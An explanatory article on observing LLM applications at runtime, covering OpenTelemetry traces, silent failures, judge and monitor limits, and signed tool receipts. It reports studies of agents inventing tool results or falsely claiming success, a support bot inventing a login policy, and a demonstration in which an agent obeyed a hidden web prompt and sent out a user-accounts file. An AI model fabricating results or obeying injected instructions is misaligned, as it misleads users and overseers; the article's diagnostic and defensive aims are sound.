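# Runtime observability for LLM applications: logs, retrieval traces, budgets and fail-closed design

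## Why can an LLM application fail while its monitors show nothing wrong?

Runtime observability means recording what software does while it runs, in enough detail to work out later what happened and why. An LLM application is software that calls a large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text, and displays or acts on its output. Examples include support chatbots, coding assistants and programs that issue refunds for a company. Ordinary monitoring detects when software crashes, slows down or returns an error. An LLM application can give a customer a well-written but false answer without doing any of these.

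In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, noticed that it logged them out when they switched computers. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that those who asked customer support got an email from "Sam", a bot, which explained the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. There was no new policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", though that wording comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Reports of cancelled subscriptions followed, and Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

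Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces The Register's account, gives the real cause of the logouts as a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections, the bug created unwanted sessions.

Anysphere's dashboards probably showed nothing wrong that week, judging by what such dashboards usually track. The usual list comes from *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, and has four items: latency (how long requests take), traffic (how many arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how close the machines are to full). In the case of Sam's email, a message would have come in, the model would have returned a reply after a normal delay with HTTP status 200, the code for success, and the mail server would have accepted the reply. None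 of this would have triggered an alert.

Google's engineers count a response with a success code but the wrong content as an error, and say that only end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole system as a user would, can detect it. This works for a web shop, where a test can request the page for black shoes and check that black shoes come back. Such a test is hard to write for a support bot, because users ask free-text questions that nobody has worded quite that way before, and no one has the expected answer on file.

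### What happens during a run

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. This procedure doesn't check whether a likely continuation is true. A model could therefore invent a rule of one device per subscription because a software company's support desk might plausibly write one.

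The model itself also keeps nothing of a conversation between calls. Any context it needs must be in the prompt, the text sent with each call. The ordinary code that puts it there is called the harness.

Suppose a customer asks a support bot why the program keeps logging her out. In a step called retrieval, the harness searches the company's help pages for passages that resemble the question and adds the best few to the prompt, next to the company's instructions and the customer's email. It then sends the prompt to the model (the model call). The model may return a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the active sessions for this account". The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the harness does, then adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. An application is an agent when the model chooses the next step in a loop like this. The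 loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the harness stops it.

Every part of the run passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to keep records. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its *Observability primer* defines the basic terms. A log is a timestamped message that need not belong to any particular request. A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as the error rate for the last five minutes. A span records one operation, with its start time, its duration, a link to the operation that caused it, and attributes (labelled details such as a status code). A trace is the tree of all the spans from one run, which share an identifier.

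Tracing predates LLM applications. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described how Google followed a single web search across what could be thousands of machines. An engineer who saw only that the search was slow could not tell which service was at fault. Dapper gave each operation a span that carried its parent's identifier, so engineers could rebuild the whole tree afterwards. For privacy, it recorded the names of the calls but not the data they carried, unless a developer chose to add some. That default is reasonable for finding a slow server, but it would have left out the only data that mattered in the case of Sam's email.

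An invented trace of a similar run, with made-up times, makes the point.

| Span | Parent | Time | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle email | none | 6.1 s | OK | "Why does switching computers log me out?" |
| Search help pages | Handle email | 0.2 s | OK | Pages on pricing, installation and shortcuts |
| Model call | Handle email | 5.3 s | OK | "Your plan allows one device at a time." |
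| Send reply | Handle email | 0.4 s | OK | The same sentence |

The run looks healthy without the last column, but a reader who sees that column can tell in seconds that no retrieved page had anything to do with logins. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between parts of an agent's log. The hierarchy, span types and model names are structured because the recording code fixes their form in advance, while the questions, retrieved passages and model messages are mostly free text. A dashboard can easily count the structured part, but a person or another program has to read the rest.

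### Errors that never reach the monitor

Some runs do produce an error, but a model then turns it into plausible prose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system. In one incident, a malformed character in scraped text cut a request short, and the system rejected the request with HTTP status 400 (bad request). A logging function wrote the error to the same output stream as the data, so the error text ended up in a cache that a later model call was supposed to use as a source of themes for a digest. The model produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models), and the user received it as a routine item.

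Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The term extends gray failure, an older idea from cloud computing in which a component degrades while its detector reports that it is healthy. The assistant's 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) kept passing through most of the incidents. A person discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing that something looked wrong. That figure should be discounted because Wu built and runs the system, and the study deliberately excluded anything the tests had caught.

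Other runs contain no error at any layer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, queried a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size, and every call returned HTTP 200. With the seniority given as "vp" and the size as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 records. When "vp" was changed to "vice_president", it returned none. When the size was written as "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter, so the server had evidently ignored the filter.

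These silent failures come from how companies document their services. When the machine-readable description of a service lists the permitted values, software can reject a wrong one, and in all 111 such trials a malformed value produced a proper error. When the values appear only in prose written for people, software can't enforce them, and 44 of 61 malformed values failed silently. In full runs against such services, agents told the user that nothing existed in 41% of cases, made up a figure in 12%, and never repaired the query.

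### Four failures that look alike

Most of these failures are what a customer would call hallucination, in the broad sense of output that states as fact something false or unsupported by the evidence the system had. The term is too broad for whoever has to repair the application, because it covers at least four different faults.

A retrieval span could help explain the error in Sam's email. If a help page said that customers may use several machines but the search never found it, the span would list documents that don't mention logins, and the search would need fixing. If the search did find the page and the model misreported it, the span would contain a passage that contradicts the answer, and a better search wouldn't help. The published accounts don't establish which of these happened at Anysphere, or whether the bot retrieved anything at all.

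An answer can also report the result of an action that never took place. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that announced a refund of $686 when the database held no record of it. In two customer-service test domains, 45 to 48% of failed runs ended in a false claim of success. If the harness records every tool call, an operator can check such a claim by looking for a refund span whose result matches what the agent told the customer. If there is no such span, the model made the result up.

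Finally, an agent may break a rule even when its actions are real and their results genuine. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an existing appointment until the agent has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, but every tool call succeeds. In another example, an expenses agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and every span completes normally. Even a detailed trace will look fine if it omits the rule the agent was supposed to follow. Exposing the scheduling fault requires comparing that rule with the tool calls, in order and with their arguments. Exposing the expenses fault requires the receipt and the category the agent chose.

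The people-search case fits none of the four. An agent that gets zero records back and reports that there are no vice presidents has accurately relayed a real tool result. Its answer is false even though it is grounded, meaning that documents or tool outputs from the same run support it. Comparing the answer with the trace will not reveal the mistake. Someone has to get evidence from outside the run, for instance by repeating the query without the filter.

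### Detecting a bad output and containing it

A check of that kind can flag a bad answer without stopping it from reaching the customer. Containment means preventing the bad answer from being sent or the bad action from being taken. If an alert about Sam's email reaches an engineer the next morning, the failure has been detected but not contained.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports silent faults in 11 of the 15 real services it covers. Seven openly available models were then tested on tasks with such faults. With no guard, 74.0% of answers were wrong. When the agent was warned based on a check of the result counts, 70.1% were still wrong. When the harness withheld suspect answers, the figure fell to 1.7%, with no loss on tasks without faults.

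Another comparison used a second language model to judge the answers. When the judge saw the results of the check but its verdict only advised the agent, 71.2% of answers were still wrong. That fell to 6.1% when the harness enforced the verdict. Enforcing the verdict without showing the judge the check's results had almost no effect, with 70.8% of answers wrong. When an answer is withheld, the customer still has to get one elsewhere.

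When an LLM application takes actions, it also matters how early a fault is caught. Wang, Pei and colleagues did 96 runs of small workflows such as order processing and planted a fault in 72 of them. Repairs made after a run ended raised the share of runs with a correct final state from 25% to 99%. But the share free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because an operation such as changing the wrong order left a permanent record that no later step could erase. Interrupting the run when a monitor detected the fault raised that share to 87.5%. The monitor caught all 72 planted faults, but it should not be expected to do as well outside a controlled test.

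Checks can also break. A system fails closed if it blocks an action or answer when a check rejects it, breaks down or lacks evidence. It fails open if it lets the action or answer through when the check breaks down or lacks evidence. Wu recorded the same personal assistant failing open. An automated tool had added validation code to eight scripts but left out a line the code needed, so the code crashed in all eight. The error handler around it caught each crash and skipped the validation, and every test passed.

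## What should be recorded for each model call, tool call and retrieval?

A trace helps diagnose a fault only if the harness recorded the details that reveal it. A hypothetical run of a clinic assistant shows which details matter. A doctor asks whether a patient, Mrs Hale, can start the antibiotic clarithromycin. The harness searches the clinic's guidelines. The model then requests her medication list, calls a separate program to check the new drug against it, and answers.

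| No. | Span | Parent | Attributes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer question | none | User Dr Lee; assistant version 3.2; OK | "Can Mrs Hale start clarithromycin today?" |
| 2 | Search guidelines | 1 | Clinic guideline index; OK | Query: "clarithromycin chest infection adult". Found: passage A on doses (score 0.91), B on penicillin allergy (0.88), C on statins (0.79). Added to prompt: A and B |
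| 3 | Model call | 1 | Model version; temperature 0; 1,900 tokens in, 30 out; finish reason "tool call"; OK | Requests Mrs Hale's medication list |
| 4 | Read patient record | 1 | Call identifier c1; read-only access; OK | Returns ramipril, levothyroxine, Zocor |
| 5 | Model call | 1 | Same model and settings; 2,140 tokens in, 45 out; finish reason "tool call"; OK | Requests a check of clarithromycin against ramipril, levothyroxine and Zocor |
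| 6 | Check interactions | 1 | Call identifier c2; OK | Sent: clarithromycin, ramipril, levothyroxine. Returned: "No interactions found" |
| 7 | Model call | 1 | Same model and settings; 2,210 tokens in, 35 out; finish reason "stop"; OK | "Yes. It does not interact with any of her current medicines." |

The answer is wrong. Zocor is a brand of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that patients must not take with clarithromycin, because the antibiotic raises blood levels of simvastatin, which can cause severe muscle damage. A good model may have learned this in training, but here it relied on the checker. The checker accepts only generic names, so the harness translated the list before sending it. The harness found no match for "Zocor" and left it out without raising an error.

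The guidelines could have prevented the mistake. The search found the instruction for doctors to stop simvastatin during the course, which was in passage C. But it ranked that passage third, and the harness had room for only two.

### Model calls

The harness should record both the model name it requested and the exact version that answered. Programs often request a model by a general name, and the provider decides which version answers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers these calls, has separate fields for the two, with "gpt-4" as an example of the requested name and "gpt-4-0613" of the version that answered. If the provider points the general name at a newer version, the assistant may start to answer differently although nobody at the clinic changed anything. A record of both names shows when the version changed.

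The span should also record the settings, including temperature and seed. Temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices, and reusing it makes the same output more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An engineer can't rely on reproducing Mrs Hale's answer by sending the prompt again, and so needs a saved copy of the original reply.

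Token counts can be used to explain cost and delay, and sometimes to help diagnose a fault. The prompt in span 7 is only 25 tokens longer than the prompt and reply of span 5 combined, so the checker's result must have been very short. That fits a bare "No interactions found" better than a report on each medicine.

The finish reason records why the model stopped. It is "stop" when the reply was complete and "length" when the model reached its token limit. A reply cut off at the limit could end at "Yes, she can take it" and omit "but she must stop the simvastatin first".

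The span also needs the full reply and the full prompt as sent to the model, including the instructions, conversation, retrieved passages, tool results and descriptions of the available tools. The prompt template alone wouldn't show that passage C was missing, but its name and version are worth keeping because they let an engineer find every other run that used it.

### Tool calls

The harness should record the arguments it passed to the tool as well as those the model requested. These can differ because harnesses translate names, fill in defaults and drop values they can't match. In the clinic run, the model's request is in the reply of span 5. If span 6 didn't include the arguments passed to the checker, an engineer would assume that the checker had received Zocor and would look for a bug there.

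The span should record the result exactly as the tool returned it. If the harness shortens a long result before adding it to the prompt, comparing the span with the next model call's prompt shows what was left out. Errors need their own field, with a type such as "timeout", to keep later steps from treating them as data, which happened in Wu's personal assistant.

The harness should copy the identifier of each tool call a model requests into the tool's span. A model can request several calls at once, and the results may come back in a different order, so the identifier is needed to match each result to its request. It also helps expose results that the model invented, although stronger proof requires the harness to sign the record. For a call that changes something in another system, such as a booking, the span should include that system's reference number so that a person can look it up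 there.

### Retrieval

A retrieval span first records the query the search engine received, which is often not the user's question. Dr Lee asked about Mrs Hale, but the search was for chest infections in adults and didn't mention her other medicines. A better query might have moved passage C up the list.

The record should also include the identifier and version of each document. If the clinic revises its guideline on Monday and an engineer investigates on Friday, the identifier alone leads to the new text, which may contain a warning that was not in the version the model received.

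Ranks and scores help the engineer choose a repair. Passage C ranked third with a score of 0.79, close behind B, so including a third passage would have been enough. If it had ranked fortieth, the clinic would have needed a better search.

Finally, the span should list the passages that entered the prompt. A list of the search results would include passage C and wrongly suggest that the model had ignored the warning. Someone might then replace the model, which would not fix the fault.

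### Permissions and approvals

To show whether the assistant had permission to act, a tool span must also record whose authority the call used, what that authority covered and which rule allowed the call. In span 4 these might be Dr Lee's login, read access to the records of Dr Lee's own patients, and the clinic's rule that an assistant gets no more access than the doctor using it. Dr Lee's name alone would not show that Dr Lee was allowed to open this particular record.

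When a person approves a call, the harness should store the exact text that person saw, together with the call's identifier, so that an auditor can compare the text with the executed arguments. Suppose the assistant could also issue prescriptions, and the harness asked Dr Lee to confirm each one. A record that Dr Lee clicked "approve" at 10:14 would prove little if the harness changed the prescription afterwards, as it changed the list of medicines.

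### What OpenTelemetry makes optional

Makers of monitoring software at first used their own names for these fields. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions set common names and definitions. For example, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` is the number of tokens in the prompt. The conventions also give each field a requirement level. Instrumentation, the code that does the recording, must fill in required fields, should fill in recommended ones, and leaves opt-in fields empty unless a developer turns them on. Some fields are required only under a condition, such as the error type when a call fails.

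The table sorts the fields by level, as they stood in April 2026.

| Span | Required or recommended | Opt-in | No dedicated field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation, provider, model requested, model that answered, settings, token counts, finish reason | Instructions, prompt, reply, tool descriptions | |
| Tool call | Tool name, call identifier, error type | Arguments, result | Permissions, approvals |
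| Retrieval | Data source | Query, document identifiers, scores | Document versions, passages that entered the prompt |

Only the last two columns expose the clinic's two faults. With default settings, the trace would contain model names, token counts and durations, but neither "Zocor" nor passage C. A developer who turns on prompt recording could at least see which passages the model received.

OpenTelemetry has good reasons for this default. Content is often large and sensitive, storing it costs money, privacy law may restrict it, and the staff who watch server speeds may have no business reading patients' records. The document gives application developers three options:

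- Record no content, which is the default.
- Record it on the spans. This suits testing before release, or storage that meets the privacy rules.
- Keep it in separate storage with its own access controls and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with sensitive data or a large volume of it.

A clinic would want the third option, but the document still listed a common way to write the references as a to-do, so the clinic would have had to devise its own.

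Automatic instrumentation libraries can miss tool calls because tools often run in the application's own code. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for these calls by hand.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's overview page, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, listed them as "Development" in April 2026. In June they moved to their own repository. The June issue of *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a newsletter from the monitoring company Datadog, dates the move to version 1.42.0 of the general conventions and says the working group no longer has to wait for the main release cycle. OpenTelemetry confirms the move in *Moved*, a notice that points to the new repository, and in *Gen AI*, the list of attributes, which marks every current field as moved.

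*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August 2026. A team can build on the conventions now, but should expect names to change and should store the version number with each record.

### Recording inside the harness or at the boundary

A harness that records its own work can capture details that no outside observer has, such as the decision to leave out passage C. But an agent that can run commands on a computer can start programs that the harness doesn't monitor. The harness logs that a script ran successfully, but not whether the script read private files or contacted other machines.

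The alternative is to record at the boundary where the application meets the operating system and the network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. It collects one stream of model-call text and another of kernel events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a network connection. Because agents encrypt their traffic to the model provider, AgentSight attaches to the encryption library's functions and copies the text before encryption or after decryption.

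AgentSight then has to match each model reply to the events it caused. It tracks which process started which, so it can attribute a script's actions to the agent that launched it. It also looks for events in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and checks whether file names, web addresses or commands from the reply appear in the events. A second language model checks the combined record for anything that looks wrong.

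In one demonstration, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read the computer's file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged an attack. One staged attack isn't enough to establish how often the method would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

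Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run each of three tasks three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

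The average is 2.9%. With so few runs, ordinary variation in how fast the model replies could account for much of these differences. The result supports the claim that the overhead is small, but not a figure as exact as 2.9%.

If the checker ran as a separate service, boundary capture could have exposed the clinic's Zocor fault without relying on the harness, because the name appears in the model's reply but not in the request to the checker. The captured traffic wouldn't show why the harness dropped the name, or which clinic rule allowed the assistant to open the record.

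Boundary capture has since become an ordinary product. OpenTelemetry's *Blog* (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of the project's eBPF instrumentation on 30 October. For programs written in Go, OpenTelemetry recommends eBPF when developers can't rebuild the program, and hand-written instrumentation for details specific to their field. It says the methods can be combined. New Relic, a monitoring vendor, offers eBPF capture for old or third-party software that a team can't modify, and suggests using it to find services that nobody knew were calling a model. New Relic's capture recognises only supported model providers.

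If no model call appears in such a record, the service may have made none, or it may have called a provider that the recorder doesn't recognise.

### What agent logs most often leave out

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares the ones about logging on ten criteria in three groups.

- **Where** the system records: across a whole run, at individual model and tool calls, or in exchanges between agents and other components.
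- **What** it records: context such as the agent's identity and state; inputs and results; quantities such as time, tokens and cost; reasoning; and permissions.
- **How** it records: from inside the agent's software or by interception at a boundary.

Most of the systems record individual calls well, along with their inputs, results and timing, but they record reasoning, permissions and exchanges between agents less consistently. Wang and colleagues explain that operational details can be observed directly, whereas developers have to design the software to expose a reason or a permission and attach it to the right action. Only 16 of the 90 studies concern logging itself. The survey's selection rules also favour research papers over industrial documentation, so commercial products may have different gaps.

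Exchanges between agents are hard to record because each side can log only its own part. If the interaction checker were an agent run by another company, the clinic's log would contain the request and reply, and the other company's log would contain the work in between. To join the logs, both companies would have to pass on the same trace identifier and record which agent delegated what to which. One system in the survey, by Mishra and colleagues, deals with this by sending all delegated work through a shared gateway, which links each action to the authority behind it.

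When a log omits the model's reasoning, an analyst can only guess at it afterwards. Watson, a tool also in the survey, reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. For Mrs Hale's case, it might produce the plausible explanation that the model trusted the checker, but nothing in the record would confirm it. Even reasoning that the model wrote down may not match what produced the answer.

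Few of the systems combine a detailed record from inside the harness with an independent record made at the boundary. Keeping both seems worth the effort for a clinic, because the internal record shows what the harness did and staff can check its accuracy against the boundary record.

### Why a uniform format does not guarantee a uniform meaning

If every supplier to the clinic adopted OpenTelemetry's names, their records would have the same form, but the same field could still mean different things. Wang and colleagues reach this conclusion about tools that convert logs from different sources into one format. The tools rely on hand-written rules for each source, and assigning two records the same type doesn't establish that they describe the same kind of event.

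Two instrumentation libraries can record different input token counts for the same model call. Some providers cache part of a prompt so that they don't have to process it again. OpenTelemetry's definition of input tokens includes the cached ones, but some providers report them separately, so the instrumentation has to add them to the uncached count. If 1,800 of the 2,210 input tokens in span 7 came from a cache, a library that did the addition would record 2,210, and one that didn't would record 410 in the same field.

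The definitions can be ambiguous. OpenTelemetry defines a tool call's arguments as the "parameters passed to the tool call", so one library might store what the model requested and another what the harness sent. The first library would list Zocor in span 6, and the trace would not show the fault.

The field `top_k` is also ambiguous. In a model call it limits how many candidate tokens the software chooses from, but in a search "top k" usually means the number of results to return. OpenTelemetry's retrieval span includes the field with the description written for model calls, so a reader who finds the value 3 there can't be sure which meaning the developer intended. The scores that evaluation software gives to answers have a similar problem, but for these the attribute list includes a warning that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, and it provides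 a separate field for a label in words.

In practice, many libraries don't even use a uniform format. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk given in May by a Datadog engineer, compares libraries that claim to follow the conventions. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, so a monitoring system had to convert token counts to numbers before adding them up. OpenLIT recorded tool calls as attributes on the parent span instead of giving them their own spans, so a dashboard that counts tool spans would show too few or none. OpenInference and Langfuse replaced the standard names with their own. Datadog sells a competing product, but anyone can check these faults. The libraries change quickly, so some of the faults may have been fixed since the talk.

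Field names also vary with the version of the OpenTelemetry standard. Libraries that supported version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep sending the old fields until a developer switches to the new ones. Older software may also use names that have since been replaced, such as `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` for what is now `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. A dashboard that queries the wrong name displays zero and gives no error, as Groves points out, so a clinic could think it had made no model calls that day.

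Software can fix some of this. The May issue of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) describes a new component that converts OpenInference and OpenLLMetry fields to OpenTelemetry's names. But renaming a token count doesn't show whether it included cached tokens, so teams that convert their records should keep the originals. One research system in the survey stores the raw event next to the converted one.

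Groves advises developers to read the raw spans and check them with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares fields with the official list. Weaver can find a wrong field name, but it can't show whether a tool span records the arguments the model requested or the ones the harness sent. To find out, the clinic could run a test case with a medicine that the harness is known to drop, and see whether that medicine appears in span 6.

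## Can the log show that an agent invented a tool result?

The log can show this if the harness records every tool call, because an invented result then has no matching span. A user of the agent framework CrewAI described a case in the forum thread *Tools not being called*. The agent gave details of an email it had supposedly sent, but the tool server had received only requests to list its tools. The check is harder when a call ran but returned nothing usable, and it can mislead when the log is incomplete.

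### How often agents invent results

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, scored 33,583 traces from 13 agents that worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Most of these tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program can work out what the agent should have seen. Gurram's program, the validator, passes a run only if it meets four conditions:

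- The agent called the required tools.
- The harness executed them with the right arguments.
- Any changes left the system in the right state, for instance with one new appointment and not two.
- Every value in the answer, such as a temperature or a price, came from the correct tool output or from the question.

Gurram derived the expected calls from each question, because the ones stored with the tasks contradicted the question in 360 of 945 cases.

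An older scoring method searched each answer for words from a short description of the task. It passed 63.4% of 306 runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash, whereas the validator passed 5.6%. The model had executed no tool in 94% of the runs, but its answers named the right city or event, which was enough for a word match. Three human annotators made similar mistakes when they judged a sample of runs against the same kind of description. Their majority verdict differed from the validator's on 18 of the 85 runs that the validator could score, and in eight of those 18 the agent had run no tool and had only described a plausible result.

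Gurram used a simpler rule to count inventions. A run counted if it contained no tool output but its answer reported a result or action that only a tool could have supplied. Such runs made up 0% of the total for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 11% for GPT-4.1-mini, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. These are minimum figures, since the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model acting as judge flagged.

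The harness caused much of the problem. The models wrote each tool call as plain text on a line marked as an action, and ended the run with a line marked as the final answer. A model could write both in one reply. When that happened, the harness accepted the final answer and ended the run without executing the action, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's output. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs in which no tool call reached a tool.

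A harness can prevent invented tool results by cutting off the model's reply after an action, or by rejecting a final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't run. Native function calling, in which the model returns tool calls in a separate structured format, also helps. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with native function calling.

These rates don't predict how often a current agent invents results, because they are specific to this harness and all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. The simulated tools probably didn't cause the invented results. In a pilot with four OpenAI models, the models answered confidently without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones.

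Somewhat newer models still make related false claims. Advani found that the share of failed customer-service runs that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, without any check of whether it had.

### When the tool ran but returned nothing usable

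A span showing that a tool call ran doesn't prove that the model got an answer from it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that always returned useless results. When the result carried an error status, the model's replies never misled the user. When the status was "ok" but a redaction marker replaced the value, the replies misled the user 45.3% of the time. That figure includes invented values, useless text presented as the answer, and false excuses such as a nonexistent policy.

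A monitor that looks only for a tool span with the status "ok" would pass all of these answers. To catch an invented bank balance, it has to compare the balance in the answer with the recorded output.

The prompt also greatly affects how often the model misleads the user. Across all types of failure, it did so in 14.1% of cases. When Sethi and colleagues told it to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and listed the results that should count as failures, the rate fell to 0.87%. A harness can read that line with simple code and hold back the answer if the status is FAILED. They also suggest that harnesses turn empty, redacted or malformed results into explicit errors before the model sees them. They haven't tested this, but their results give good reason to expect it to work.

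### Wrong arguments, and judges that miss them

A real result can also belong to the wrong call. In another of Gurram's experiments, the harness changed one argument in the model's first tool call before the call ran. The new value was valid but wrong. For example, the harness replaced London with Manchester, so the agent received the wrong city's weather, or swapped one patient's identifier for another's. Across 1,085 altered runs, the error rate was 74.5%, compared with 52.4% in unaltered runs of the same tasks by the same models. Among altered runs in which every executed call had valid arguments, it was 71.0%, compared with 26.3% in the matching unaltered runs. Agents rarely recovered by noticing the wrong result and repeating the call correctly.

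A panel of three LLM judges scored the same pairs and found a rise of only 2.5 points, from 67.2% to 69.7%, which could be chance. The judges compared each answer with a description such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". They didn't read the log, so they couldn't check whether a temperature came from the right call, or from any call at all.

A judge therefore needs to see the executed calls and their outputs, but that may not be enough. Advani gave five judge models the full record of customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Their AUROC is the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. They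 included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

Advani's simple classifier, trained on word frequencies, scored 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Its score also fell to about 0.67 to 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa. It could help staff choose which runs to review, but it isn't reliable enough to block answers by itself.

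Ordinary code can make some of the most useful comparisons without a judge. For example, if the user asked about London but the harness executed a call for Manchester, comparing the two cities would expose the fault. Gurram suggests a check of this kind. A monitor triggered by tool errors would miss the fault because the call succeeds. Gurram's own monitor of that type fired no more often on altered runs than on unaltered ones.

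### How signed receipts work

All these checks are reliable only if the model can't write to the log. If the prompt contains plain-text records of past calls, a model can imitate them. TechNewsWorld describes an agent whose summarised history included plain-text markers of the tools it had called, a safeguard that "backfired". A receipt is harder to imitate because the harness signs it with a key the model can't read.

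*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one such system, NabaOS. Suppose Dr Lee asks the clinic assistant whether the laboratory has written about Mrs Hale, and the mail search returns three messages.

1. The harness runs the search and creates a receipt. It contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, the duration, the number of results (three) and key facts such as the senders. It also contains a hash of the arguments and a hash of the raw output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
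2. The harness signs the receipt with HMAC-SHA256, a function that combines data with a secret key: `signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)`. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature.
3. The harness gives the model the search output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key. It asks the model to label each claim by its source, such as tool output, inference, an outside source or an absence of results, and to cite a receipt.
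4. The model writes "The laboratory sent five messages", labels the claim as tool output and cites the receipt.
5. The harness looks up the receipt, checks the signature and compares the numbers. Five doesn't match three.
6. Dr Lee sees the answer with a warning, or doesn't see it at all if the clinic has set the harness to block contradictions.

The published formula for the signature leaves out the number of results and the key facts, although Basu says the signature protects the number. Someone with access to the stored receipt could change the number from three to five, and the signature would still be valid. Signing every field would fix this.

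Basu tested NabaOS on 1,200 answers with planted errors and 600 without, in four languages. Each type of error appeared 200 times.

| Planted error | Evidence against it | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a call that never ran | No receipt with the cited identifier | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool found something | Number of results above zero | 91.3% |
| Wrong name, price or other fact | Facts in the receipt | 89.1% |
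| Wrong number of results | Number in the receipt | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | Claim missing from the recorded facts | 82.3% |
| Citation of a page the agent never fetched | No record of a fetch, or a new fetch that fails | 78.4% |

The check added about 12 milliseconds per answer and raised a false alarm on 4% of clean answers. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six equally common types average 87%.

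Tool results that a model invents may be harder to catch than the ones Basu planted. To simulate a call that never ran, Basu inserted a reference to a nonexistent identifier into an otherwise correct answer, which a simple lookup can detect. A model that invents a result might cite no identifier, or cite a genuine receipt from another call. The harness then has to find the claim in free text and work out which receipt should support it.

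NabaOS also relies on the model to supply correct labels. Between 8 and 15% of answers had no labels, depending on the model, and NabaOS treats these answers as entirely unsupported. A model could also label an inference as tool output. Checks for missing calls and wrong numbers still work in that case because they don't use the labels.

### Signing outside the agent's process

If an agent can run code inside the program that signs the receipts, it may be able to read the signing key. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing into a separate program that relays every call between the agent and its tool servers. This program signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An auditor can therefore verify a receipt without being able to forge one, which isn't possible with HMAC because it uses the same key to sign and verify.

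Each receipt also records whether the tool succeeded, reported an error, rejected the call before running it, or crashed partway through. Only a receipt for a successful call can support a claim that the agent has done something.

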